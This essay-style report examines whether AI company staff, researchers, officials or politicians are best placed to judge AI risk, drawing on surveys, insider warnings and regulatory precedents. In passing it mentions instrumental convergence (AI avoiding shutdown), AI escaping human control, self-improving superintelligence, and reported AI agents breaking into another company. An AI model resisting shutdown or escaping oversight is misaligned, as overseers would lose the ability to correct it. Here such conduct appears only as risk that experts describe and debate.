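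Outsiders have reason to doubt some of what company staff tell them. In informal polls, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people had given them with little thought and because a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. Staff also see only their own company's models. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimated acceleration falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other companies, and that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

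Inside knowledge is therefore most valuable for judging the present and the next few months. One of the internal models had finished training in July and was still unreleased in early November, so Anthropic's staff could study its abilities at least three months before the public. This early access would help them greatly in judging what the model can do, but much less in judging how likely harm is. A government's security agencies may well know more than the company about who is planning attacks and which networks are vulnerable.

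Outsiders can close some of the gap using figures that companies publish. Anthropic said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, inferred from this that AI coding tools alone had more than doubled the output of the company's researchers. The inference depends on a line of code being worth as much as it used to be, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

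When METR worked inside Anthropic, it could replace this sort of guesswork with internal data, but Lorica points out that it couldn't freely use the company's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic also had the right to redact anything non-public from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. A politician can therefore read METR's conclusions and learn roughly where the gaps are, but can't check the reasoning. This is better than relying on the company's word, because METR has less to gain from a flattering answer, but it is still much weaker evidence than a test result that another evaluator could rerun.

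The people who saw the evidence were still not very sure of their conclusions. METR found no major obstacle to further progress over the following 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR had no confidence in this finding and that its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment. METR added that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both unsure how to interpret much of the redacted material. MacKenzie would have expected this uncertainty from people so close to the evidence.

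## How AI researchers weigh harm against benefit

Critics say that AI researchers give too little weight to harm. They mean that researchers may accept more risk from a model than other people would, even when they know exactly what it can do. The most direct test is to compare researchers' answers with the public's answers to the same questions.

### Researchers and the public

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London ran the biggest survey from June 20 to July 22, 2024, and published it in March 2026. They emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. Of these researchers, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the UK public by the Office for National Statistics, the figures were 57% and 28%. Part of the gap arises because a larger share of the public chose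 neither answer. Excluding everyone who chose neither, 91% of researchers and 67% of the public thought the benefits at least matched the risks.

Researchers and the public disagreed more about AI's benefits than about which harms to worry about. In the UK survey, 36% of the public didn't believe AI would have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with under 1% of researchers. But both groups picked disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime as the three leading harms. So a researcher who tolerates more risk than a voter may do so because they expect greater benefits. That expectation could be wrong, as the machine-learning experts' forecasts were in METR's first programming trial. A researcher who overestimates the benefits will want to release too much even if they judge the harms perfectly.

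O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, and they analysed answers from only about 4% of the people they invited. Those who replied may have been unusually interested in AI's social effects or keen to defend the field. The researchers lived all over the world, although those based in the UK didn't differ much from the rest. They answered before the large advances of 2025 and 2026, which could have changed their view of both risks and benefits.

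The survey also provides little evidence about frontier AI companies, because 77% of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Researchers in firms were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, but also slightly more likely to name job losses as their main worry (9% against 7%). Researchers in all sectors were about equally likely to agree that most people don't understand the risks and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them.

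According to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the same survey, researchers tend to hold a "deficit model" of the public, the belief that people mistrust a technology because they don't understand it. A researcher who believes this may treat public opposition to a release as a reason to communicate better, even when the public understands the risk and doesn't want to take it.

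Two groups can agree about which harms matter most and still disagree about how large those harms are. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 120 AI experts and 400 registered US voters to rate the likelihood and severity of 18 risks, from loss of privacy to the collapse of civilisation. Both groups thought existential risks were much less likely than economic or ethical ones, but much worse if they happened. Overall, voters rated the risks as more likely and more severe than the experts did, and a larger share of them wanted to slow AI down.

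Gruetzemacher and colleagues said they couldn't tell whether the experts were playing down risks that they help to create or the voters were overreacting to vivid dangers such as terrorism. Only about 15% of the experts wanted technology companies to manage the risks of advanced AI, compared with 26% of voters, so the experts weren't simply defending the industry. More than half of each group preferred international bodies.

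The Pew Research Center found a similar mixture of optimism and concern in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Among 1,013 experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. But both groups worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Experts at universities were less confident than those at private companies that firms would develop AI responsibly.

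The survey that best separates risk from benefit is by Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025), who questioned 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public. They sorted people into five groups by their pattern of answers about risks and benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues give the results:

| View of AI | AI scientists | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
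| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The most common view among the scientists was that AI has high risks and high benefits, and they were nearly twice as likely as the public to hold it. This suggests that researchers do notice the harm, though they may still accept too much of it.

Expertise may also explain less of these gaps than it seems. In *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (2001), the psychologists Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed earlier comparisons of experts and the public. They found little good evidence that the two groups judge risks differently, or that experts judge them more accurately. In many of the studies, the groups also differed in social and demographic characteristics known to affect how people judge risk. The same problem applies here, since 81% of the University College London respondents were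 men and 71% had doctorates. A better test would compare AI researchers with similarly educated people of the same age and sex who work in other fields.

### Extinction as a worry and as a probability

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers by hand. About 3% of the answers were about existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use, 10% for misuse, 9% for misinformation and 7% for jobs. They concluded that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology rather than a potential superintelligence, meaning a system that greatly exceeds the best human minds.

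The 3% for existential risk partly reflects how they sorted the answers. They counted alignment and control (4%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2%) and human disempowerment (1%) separately. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. Adding these categories to existential risk gives about 10%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into more than one category.

A person's biggest worry is a poor guide to how likely they think different harms are. Someone could believe that AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction and still name misinformation as their biggest worry, because it is already happening.

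In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the survey, whose 2,778 respondents had all published in leading AI journals or conferences. The mean was higher, at 16.2% among the 1,321 who answered this version of the question, because a minority gave very high figures. Answers ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which compares them with the answers of AI models.

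About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction.

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that the survey's framing undermines these results. They say it treated researchers as having special knowledge of the future, and that asking for a single probability hid the researchers' uncertainty and excluded other ideas of risk. They also note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. Katja Grace, who has led the survey since 2016, responded to the main criticisms she knew of in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, where she said misunderstandings had led people to underrate the survey's methods.

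The estimates depend on the question's wording. When AI Impacts asked a separate group of respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control AI, the median was 10%. That was twice the overall figure, even though losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction and so should be less likely. The result suggests that many researchers had no settled estimate and produced one when asked.

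A politician therefore shouldn't treat 5% as a measurement. The answers are still good evidence that many AI researchers don't think the danger is negligible, even though the 3% in the other survey might suggest they do.

Experts who specialise in AI's harms give higher figures. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study run in late 2025, in which experts gave anonymous ratings, saw one another's reasons and could then revise their answers. The 272 participants gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome over the following five years if organisations took no further precautions. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

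"Catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so these figures aren't comparable with the estimates of extinction. The panel thought AI developers and governments had the most responsibility for dealing with the risks, and that users and the general public were the most vulnerable to them.

### Technical skill and knowledge of AI safety

Researchers may disagree partly because they have read different things. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience, about two-thirds of them academics, and asked how well they knew four ideas from AI safety research and four from machine learning.

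One of the safety ideas in the survey was instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off. This prediction is central to the argument that advanced AI could be dangerous without anyone intending it. 63% of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name, and 33% said the same of the alignment problem. The respondents least worried about catastrophe were also the least familiar with the safety ideas.

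The respondents fell roughly into two camps. One saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while the other expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers rated the claim that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly 1.3 on average, compared with 2.9 for other academics and 2.7 for people in industry. The safety researchers knew slightly less about machine learning than the others.

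These results give politicians reason not to assume that a brilliant engineer has thought carefully about catastrophic risk. But they don't show that learning about AI safety makes people's estimates more accurate. People who already find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it, and some of those who know the arguments best may have learned them from colleagues who all agree. The sample was also small and included only ten safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship programme. The response rate was 10%.

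Even though the concepts were unfamiliar, about 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. However, 43% thought that people generally overstate these risks.

### Warnings from inside Anthropic

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also wrote that many executives and senior researchers sounded calmer in the press than in private.

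Two team leaders who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance of this happening within the next decade at more than 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). He said the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads research on supervising advanced systems, wrote that extinction, or something similarly bad, could happen in the next few years, and that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*).

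Hubinger's estimate covers only ten years and excludes disempowerment, yet it is higher than the median in the 2023 survey. That counts against the idea that company researchers are complacent. But these three people chose to speak, and two of them work on AI safety, so they may not be typical. Marks based his remark about seniority on his impression of his colleagues, not on a survey. It has some support from VandeHei and Allen, who had talked for months with dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI and found them increasingly frightened.

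Some critics think such warnings are marketing, because a technology that could end the world must be powerful and therefore valuable. If fear raises AI companies' share prices, a researcher's warning doesn't deserve the extra credibility it had in the model of advice.

Marketing is a weak explanation of Coxon's behaviour. He had been at Anthropic for only four months and left before any of his shares vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Hubinger's admission would also be strange advertising for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). All three probably meant what they wrote, but sincere people can be wrong about the risk. The security experts in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* thought the known incidents called for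 tighter oversight rather than panic.

The warnings were also mainly about future systems. In Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, Hubinger described the risk from present models as low and said he feared superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals, but he expected the pressure to do so to grow. Someone could accept everything they wrote and still support every model release Anthropic had made so far.

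### Why people build what they fear

A researcher who puts the chance of extinction above 10% and keeps working on AI looks either insincere or reckless. Coxon said that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but keep working because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. ABC Color's *Políticos y expertos alertan de riesgos de la IA* (2026) reports a similar account from Marks, who mentioned commercial incentives as well as the belief that less careful rivals would misuse the technology or develop it less safely.

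For example, a researcher might think the chance of catastrophe is 12% if her company stops and its rivals continue, 10% if it stays in the race and persuades others to adopt its safety methods, and 3% if every company slows down together. She would prefer a joint slowdown, but without one she would keep building and truthfully say that the risk is 10%. This fits the behaviour of the more than 1,300 AI company employees who signed an open letter in July asking the US government to support international efforts to pace AI development.

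By her own forecasts, she does not give too little weight to harm, since continuing reduces the risk by two percentage points. But her argument depends on that difference, which nobody can measure. If her company's presence makes its rivals hurry, the risk might be only 9% without it, and she should stop. Her salary, her shares and her interest in the work all make the estimate that favors continuing more attractive. Several such researchers at one company could sincerely agree on an answer that an outsider would doubt. Researchers at each rival company could also believe that theirs was the careful one, and then all the companies would continue for the same reason.

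An AI researcher with valuable shares in her company may well be accepting too much risk by the public's standard, even if her forecasts are right. If AI goes well, she gains much more than a typical nurse or farmer, but a catastrophe would kill them all. She can therefore find a gamble attractive that they would not. Coxon raised a related objection, to who had made the decision as well as to the size of the risk, when he wrote that such a gamble "should not be launched from a private company's Slack".

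### Money, selection and competition

Research on other technologies suggests that an expert's employer affects their view of risk. In *Intuitive Toxicology* (1992), Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic surveyed members of the Society of Toxicology and the public about the dangers of chemicals. Toxicologists in industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did. The toxicologists also disagreed sharply about whether animal studies can predict a chemical's effects on people. Estimating those effects therefore involves a lot of judgement, and forecasting a catastrophe from AI involves even more.

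Money is one possible explanation for a difference like this, since people may find it easier to believe a product is safe when they are paid to work on it. But people who already think chemicals are safe may also be more willing to work for a chemical company. Kraus and colleagues surveyed people only once, so their results can't separate the two explanations. In AI, a study that followed researchers as they moved between universities and companies could show whether their estimates changed after the move.

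The evidence from AI surveys is more limited. In his survey, Field defined artificial general intelligence as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. He found that 36% of industry respondents and 23% of academics wanted to develop it as fast as possible. But only 18 respondents were from industry, so the gap would have closed if two or three of them had answered differently.

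Within an organisation, managers may be more optimistic than technical staff. The physicist Richard Feynman found an extreme case in 1986, when he helped investigate the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA's managers gave figures as low as 1 in 100,000. The engineers were about right, as two of the shuttles' 135 missions ended in disaster.

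Feynman thought the managers might have given their figure to reassure the government and keep their funding, or might have believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. Marks's account suggests that at Anthropic, by contrast, worry is greatest near the top. But if Coxon is right about what executives say in private, a politician could still hear a more reassuring version than the company's staff do.

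People who expect AI to do great things are more likely to study it, so surveys of the field may contain too many optimists. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mentions this problem among the limits of expert surveys. Resignations like Coxon's could also make a company's staff more optimistic on average over time, because the most worried people leave.

Selection can also work in the other direction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard, answering a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey before the event began, gave a mean estimate of 50.5%. This was about three times the researchers' mean, though the question was slightly different and more than two years had passed since the survey. A politician who chooses between a panel of machine-learning engineers and a panel of people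 who study AI's harms is therefore partly choosing what advice to receive.

Competition can lead to dangerous decisions even when nobody is unusually greedy or optimistic. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study rated competition between AI developers and between states as the most severe risk, tied with dangerous capabilities, and gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If competition is the main cause, putting more cautious researchers in charge of one company would achieve little, because that company would either fall behind or come under the same pressure. A limit on every company would let cautious researchers slow down without letting a less cautious rival get ahead, but no single company can impose one.

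## What politicians know about AI risk, and how they decide

Only governments can limit every company at once, and most of the politicians who would have to vote for a limit have no technical training. They probably understand the risks of AI less well than researchers do, though there is little direct evidence. Pollsters have asked politicians whether they feel informed and what worries them, but have rarely tested what they know. Knowledge is also only part of what a politician needs, since someone who knows a lot could still decide badly. A politician who knows little could have the sense to ask someone who has tested the model.

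### What legislators say about themselves

The largest survey of elected politicians is now rather old. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 county, municipal and township politicians in 2022 and 504 in 2023, before and after the public became aware of ChatGPT. Asked to imagine making decisions about AI in their current position, 52% said they would not feel adequately informed, and 30% said they would.

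British members of parliament gave similar answers. YouGov surveyed 108 of them in May 2023 for Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023). Only 23% felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society, although 44% were optimistic about it. Carter's *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI* reports that just 6% believed existing regulators had the skills for the job.

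These answers measure confidence, which is a poor proxy for knowledge. A politician who has used a chatbot a few times may feel better informed than one who has read enough to notice how much the experts disagree. The politician who admits to not understanding may also be safer to trust with a decision about releasing an AI system, because they are more likely to ask for help.

The local politicians' other answers show that Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations about most of AI's effects but disagreed about what to do. In 2023, 84% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans wanted the government to regulate AI. A Republican who opposed regulation might have understood the risks as well as a Democrat who supported it, but had less trust in government to reduce them. If so, explaining the risks again would not change that politician's vote.

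Their views also changed quickly. Support for regulation rose from 56% to 74% between the two surveys, and the share expecting AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Hatz and colleagues think further jumps in support are likely as AI advances. If that is right, politicians are more responsive than their low confidence suggests, but they tend to act after a visible change rather than before it.

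Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports a smaller survey, an anonymous poll of 40 members of Ohio's legislature that March. Most of them used AI in their work, but 38% were undecided about whether government should use it more. Among the Democrats, 73% wanted the federal government to regulate AI, compared with 28% of the Republicans, who more often preferred the states.

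The communications consultancy Teneo commissioned a survey of 102 British MPs in early 2026. *Persuasion with Precision* (2026) reports that 59% picked a safety or security argument as the one most likely to turn MPs against wider use of AI. About half of them chose fraud and abuse, and the rest chose the argument that AI is developing faster than regulation and could do large-scale or irreversible harm. Only 17% picked the loss of middle-income jobs.

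The MPs' answers suggest that the idea of irreversible harm from AI is familiar in parliament. They don't show what the MPs themselves knew or even believed, because the MPs were judging what would persuade their colleagues. MPs seem less sure what should reassure them. A third thought the best reassurance was that AI would probably augment more jobs than it replaced, and only 10% chose the fact that a government institute tests advanced models before release.

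Hale reports in *'The next few months and years will be pivotal'* that many British technology workers doubt that politicians understand AI. The workers did not understand politicians especially well either. When Teneo asked 502 of them which argument would turn MPs against AI, 44% chose one about safety or security.

### What national security officials think

Politicians don't have to rely on their own knowledge, because officials brief them. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 US national security practitioners and policymakers between April 30 and July 15, 2026, for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Of these, 87% had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service, and 93% had dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy. The group included former under secretaries and retired generals.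 Few can have been politicians, since only 17% of those with government experience had worked in Congress, and that figure includes staff.

Their median best guess for when AI would reach human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains was 2032, and 80% expected it by 2035. They also gave a median probability of 33% that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years, but their answers varied widely, with the middle half running from 15% to 75%.

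Most of the officials did not expect a loss of control to be catastrophic. About a quarter gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and most of the others gave much less. A majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. The median AI researcher in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave 5%, though that question also covered permanent disempowerment. Some of the officials may have counted an AI agent that briefly escaped its operators as "outside human control", which would explain why they thought a loss of control was so much more likely than a catastrophe.

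Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. The largest group, 35% of respondents, would accept less than 1%. Another 26% would accept 5% or more, including 12% who would accept at least 20%, and 24% were too uncertain to name a limit. The respondents had broadly similar careers and access to information, so more expertise seems unlikely to lead people to agree on an acceptable level of risk.

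In a survey of 111 national security practitioners and policymakers, only 56 gave usable answers about both how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe and how much risk they would accept. Of those 56, 61% put the risk at or above the level they considered acceptable, with 45% choosing a higher range than the one they would accept and 16% choosing the same range. One of the ranges ran from 1% to just under 5%, so someone who chose it for both answers could have estimated the risk at 1% and been willing to accept 4%. Only about 25 of the 111 respondents clearly thought the risk was too high. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Tkeshelashvili describing the 61% result as a finding about loss of control, but the question was about any catastrophe caused by AI.

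The sample may also overrepresent people who are worried about AI. The institute invited 350 people through professional networks and personal recommendations, and those most interested in AI risk were probably the most likely to reply. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey as a project partner, also published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. However, Mauro notes that the survey closed just before news that AI agents from OpenAI had broken into another company, Hugging Face. Some respondents might have given higher figures a month later.

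Many of them worried that the government could not check what AI companies told it. In written answers, they complained that senior officials lacked technical expertise and that the government had no independent way to test frontier models. One warned that this made policymakers "overly reliant on industry claims". Tkeshelashvili and colleagues don't say how many respondents raised the problem, but the same problem made advice unreliable in the economists' model.

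Officials can err in either direction. Some respondents thought officials were underestimating how fast AI was improving, while others thought companies were selling the government systems that fail in security work. An official who can't test a model might overestimate its safety or usefulness, and either mistake would favour deployment. They might also restrict a model because of an exaggerated claim about its capabilities.

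### Where politicians get technical advice

The US Congress once had its own source of technical advice, the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972. A board of six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party, oversaw the work. The office cost about $20 million a year and produced around 750 reports, on subjects from acid rain to nuclear war.

Some of these reports were unwelcome. In 1984, the physicist Ashton Carter wrote a paper for the office on Ronald Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles from space. He concluded that the prospect of a near-perfect defence was too remote to base policy on. After that, many Republicans saw the office as biased against them. When the party won both houses of Congress in 1994, it withdrew the office's funding, and the office closed in September 1995.

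Supporters of the closure said that the office duplicated other agencies' work and took too long over its reports. Such delays would be a more serious problem for AI. A report on nuclear waste is still useful if it takes 18 months, but a frontier model may have several successors in that time. A modern equivalent would need to advise on a particular release within weeks and have funding that a hostile majority could not easily remove.

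Congress still gets research from the Congressional Research Service, and in 2019 the Government Accountability Office, its auditor, set up a larger team for science and technology. The UK Parliament has had an Office of Science and Technology since 1989. These bodies can explain a subject to a politician who asks, but they don't run their own tests on unreleased models.

Legislators also question experts directly. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights heard from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who is among the most pessimistic researchers in AI safety. Another witness might have told the committee almost the opposite. State legislatures seem to have benefited from academic advice when AI was a new subject. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff combined a survey of 129 state legislative offices in 2021 and 2022 with case studies of laws in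 Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found that deference to non-partisan experts helped the parties cooperate at first, but cooperation became harder as lobbyists organised and people began to connect AI with older party disputes. Only about 2% of the legislators they contacted took part in the survey, so the case studies are probably the better evidence.

In a survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff by the research firm Penta Group, 27% said AI informed their perspective on issues, up from 17% in 2025. This put AI level with experts and web searches, according to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026). The figure may not represent elected politicians well, because Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter describes the same respondents as senior staffers. AI may still influence politicians through the memos that staff write for them.

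An AI model could make a politician better informed. Anyone can ask one to explain instrumental convergence, an idea unfamiliar to most of the specialists in Field's survey. But the company that trained the model has an interest in how the politician votes. If the model's answers even slightly favoured the company's view, the same bias could reach hundreds of politicians' offices at once, even if nobody intended it.

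### Lobbying and ControlAI's campaign

Much of the other information that politicians receive comes from people who want something from them. ControlAI, a non-profit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, began approaching UK parliamentarians in December 2024 with no existing contacts. By May 5, 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed its statement, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. Of these, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. About three full-time staff did most of the work.

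The statement says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company leaders have called for action against the risk of extinction. It also says that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and asks the government for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. Of the politicians who met ControlAI's staff and did not already support the campaign, 48.5% later signed. lgonza and a co-author disclose that they belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and their figures come partly from ControlAI.

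If the figures are right, it is fairly easy to reduce politicians' ignorance of catastrophic risk, or at least to get them to speak about it. But politicians who agree to a meeting are probably more receptive than those who ignore the email. The statement also combines a factual claim, a forecast and a demand, so a signature doesn't show which of them the politician found convincing. A better test of understanding would be to give the same politicians an equally skilled briefing from the other side and count how many still wanted to sign. If most changed their minds, the campaign would have shown only that politicians tend to agree with whoever briefed them last.

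Ministers hear far more often from people who benefit from deploying AI than from people who would restrict it. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. In the department responsible for technology, industry voices outnumbered others by almost nine to one. Meetings don't prove influence, and ministers have good reasons to talk to companies that have information the government lacks.

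ControlAI's supporters have also proposed laws. In March 2026, a cross-party group of MPs tabled an amendment that would let the government order the shutdown of a data centre or AI system in an emergency. The Labour MP Alex Sobel, who drafted the amendment with ControlAI's input, later introduced a bill against superintelligence that the organisation had drawn up. Private members' bills like this very rarely become law, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Signing a statement carries little risk for a politician, so support for the campaign is weak evidence of how they would vote if a restriction threatened jobs or investment.

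### Experiments on politicians' reasoning

Even politicians who receive excellent advice may not use it well. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018), the political scientist Lior Sheffer and colleagues gave decision problems to roughly 400 sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and compared them with ordinary citizens. The politicians were at least as prone to several common errors. Their choices between a safe and a risky option changed with the wording, much like the choices in Kahneman and Tversky's epidemic problem. They were more likely than citizens to stay with a policy because it was already in place and to keep spending on a project because they had already spent a lot.

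Companies currently need no licence to release a frontier model, so the preference for existing policy works against new restrictions. If a country introduced licences, the same bias would help keep them, even if they later proved unnecessary. The reluctance to abandon a project could be a problem for governments that have invested heavily in AI, since a warning about a model might also imply that the investment was a mistake. Sensitivity to wording gives power to whoever writes the briefing. "The safeguards stop 99% of attacks" and "one attack in a hundred gets through" describe the same test result but may lead to different votes.

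Politicians can also misread evidence they dislike. For *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Martin Baekgaard and colleagues ran experiments with 954 Danish local politicians. In one type of task, the politicians saw a table of user satisfaction with two providers of a service and had to say which had done better. When the providers had neutral names, most answered correctly. Other politicians saw the same numbers with one provider labelled public and the other private. Whether services should be public or private is a long-standing ideological dispute in Denmark. About nine in ten answered correctly when the numbers supported the side they already preferred, but only around half did when the numbers went against it.

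Politicians who received more evidence relied more heavily on their existing attitudes, although Baekgaard and colleagues had expected more evidence to overcome this bias. A long safety report could have the same effect, because it gives a politician who already favours release more material to build a case with. One clear result that an independent evaluator has confirmed might be harder to explain away than many uncertain ones.

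The Danish result may overstate the problem for AI, at least for now. Parties already disagree about public and private services, while Democrats and Republicans in Hatz and colleagues' surveys still expected similar effects from AI. If catastrophic risk becomes a party issue, politicians will probably get worse at reading the evidence about it. Both sets of experiments also tested people individually. In a legislature, staff and political opponents can point out that someone has misread a table, though they may have their own attitudes to defend.

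The experiments rule out the idea that holding office makes people unusually good at weighing risks. They don't show that AI researchers would reason better, because neither experiment compared politicians with researchers. An engineer looking at disappointing safety results for a model that took a year to build also has plenty of reason to misread them.

### Why preventing a disaster wins few votes

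Even a politician who reasons perfectly may do too little about rare harms, because voters don't reward prevention. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), the economist Andrew Healy and the political scientist Neil Malhotra compared federal disaster spending in US counties with votes in presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent money on disaster relief, but not where it had spent money on preparing for disasters. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparation saved about $15 in later damage.

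A president who wants votes therefore has a reason to wait for the flood. The incentive is worse for AI, because successfully restricting a dangerous model produces no visible event, while the drawbacks are easy to see, since companies can name the products that were delayed. If the harm would have come ten years later, the politician who prevented it may have left office by then, and a successor would have been blamed for failing to act.

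Voters do have some excuse. They can see that a relief payment has arrived, but they can't easily tell whether a flood barrier was necessary or whether a politician just wanted to give a contract to a friend. An AI safety agency could be wasteful in the same way, and its supporters could always say that the absence of a catastrophe proved its worth. Independent tests would help voters as well as politicians by showing that a restricted model could do something dangerous.

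The comparison with floods also fails for the worst risks. Voters can give a government credit for helping people after a flood or a hospital cyberattack, but no voters would be left after human extinction. Smaller incidents that resemble the larger danger closely enough might still push politicians to act in time. A serious cyberattack would probably lead to rules on cyberattacks, but these might do little about a model that resists human control.

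Polls in which most Americans support safety standards, even if they slow development, are consistent with Healy and Malhotra's findings. Respondents can support a standard in a poll without giving anything up, whereas the disaster study measured how people voted when they also had to weigh the economy and other issues. Politicians may reasonably infer that voters want AI safety but will not reward anyone for providing it.

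### Governing without personal expertise

Politicians already govern dangerous technologies that they don't understand. Nobody expects a senator to assess the wiring of an airliner or the results of a cancer drug trial. Congress passed laws in 1938 and 1962 that require companies to show that a new drug is safe and effective before they sell it, and scientists at the Food and Drug Administration judge each drug. The Federal Aviation Administration does the same job for aircraft designs, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does it for nuclear power plants.

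Agencies can even turn a judgement about acceptable risk into a number. In 1986, US nuclear regulators adopted the goal that a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' risk of dying in an accident of any kind. The commissioners had to use judgement to choose 0.1% rather than 1%, because no measurement could settle the question. Once they had chosen it, engineers could estimate whether a plant met the goal, and Congress could change the law if it disagreed.

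Politicians need to know enough to set a limit and choose competent people to apply it, which is much less than they would need to know to assess a model themselves. This is a good reply to the claim that they know too little to decide about AI.

The reply depends on officials being able to check what a company says, and even an experienced agency can lose that ability. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees carry out much of the certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and a congressional investigation found that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the flight-control software. An AI regulator would have much less experience than the agency, which had been regulating aircraft for 60 years. The officials in Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' survey thought the government was already too dependent on AI companies.

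An AI regulator would also have less to measure than regulators in other fields. Aviation regulators have records of millions of flights, and drug regulators can require trials on thousands of patients. Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of a rare accident by combining the failure rates of pumps and valves, which they can test separately. Nobody can yet make a comparable estimate of the chance that a frontier model will help cause a catastrophe. If Congress passed a law limiting that chance to 0.1%, officials would have no reliable way to tell whether a model complied.

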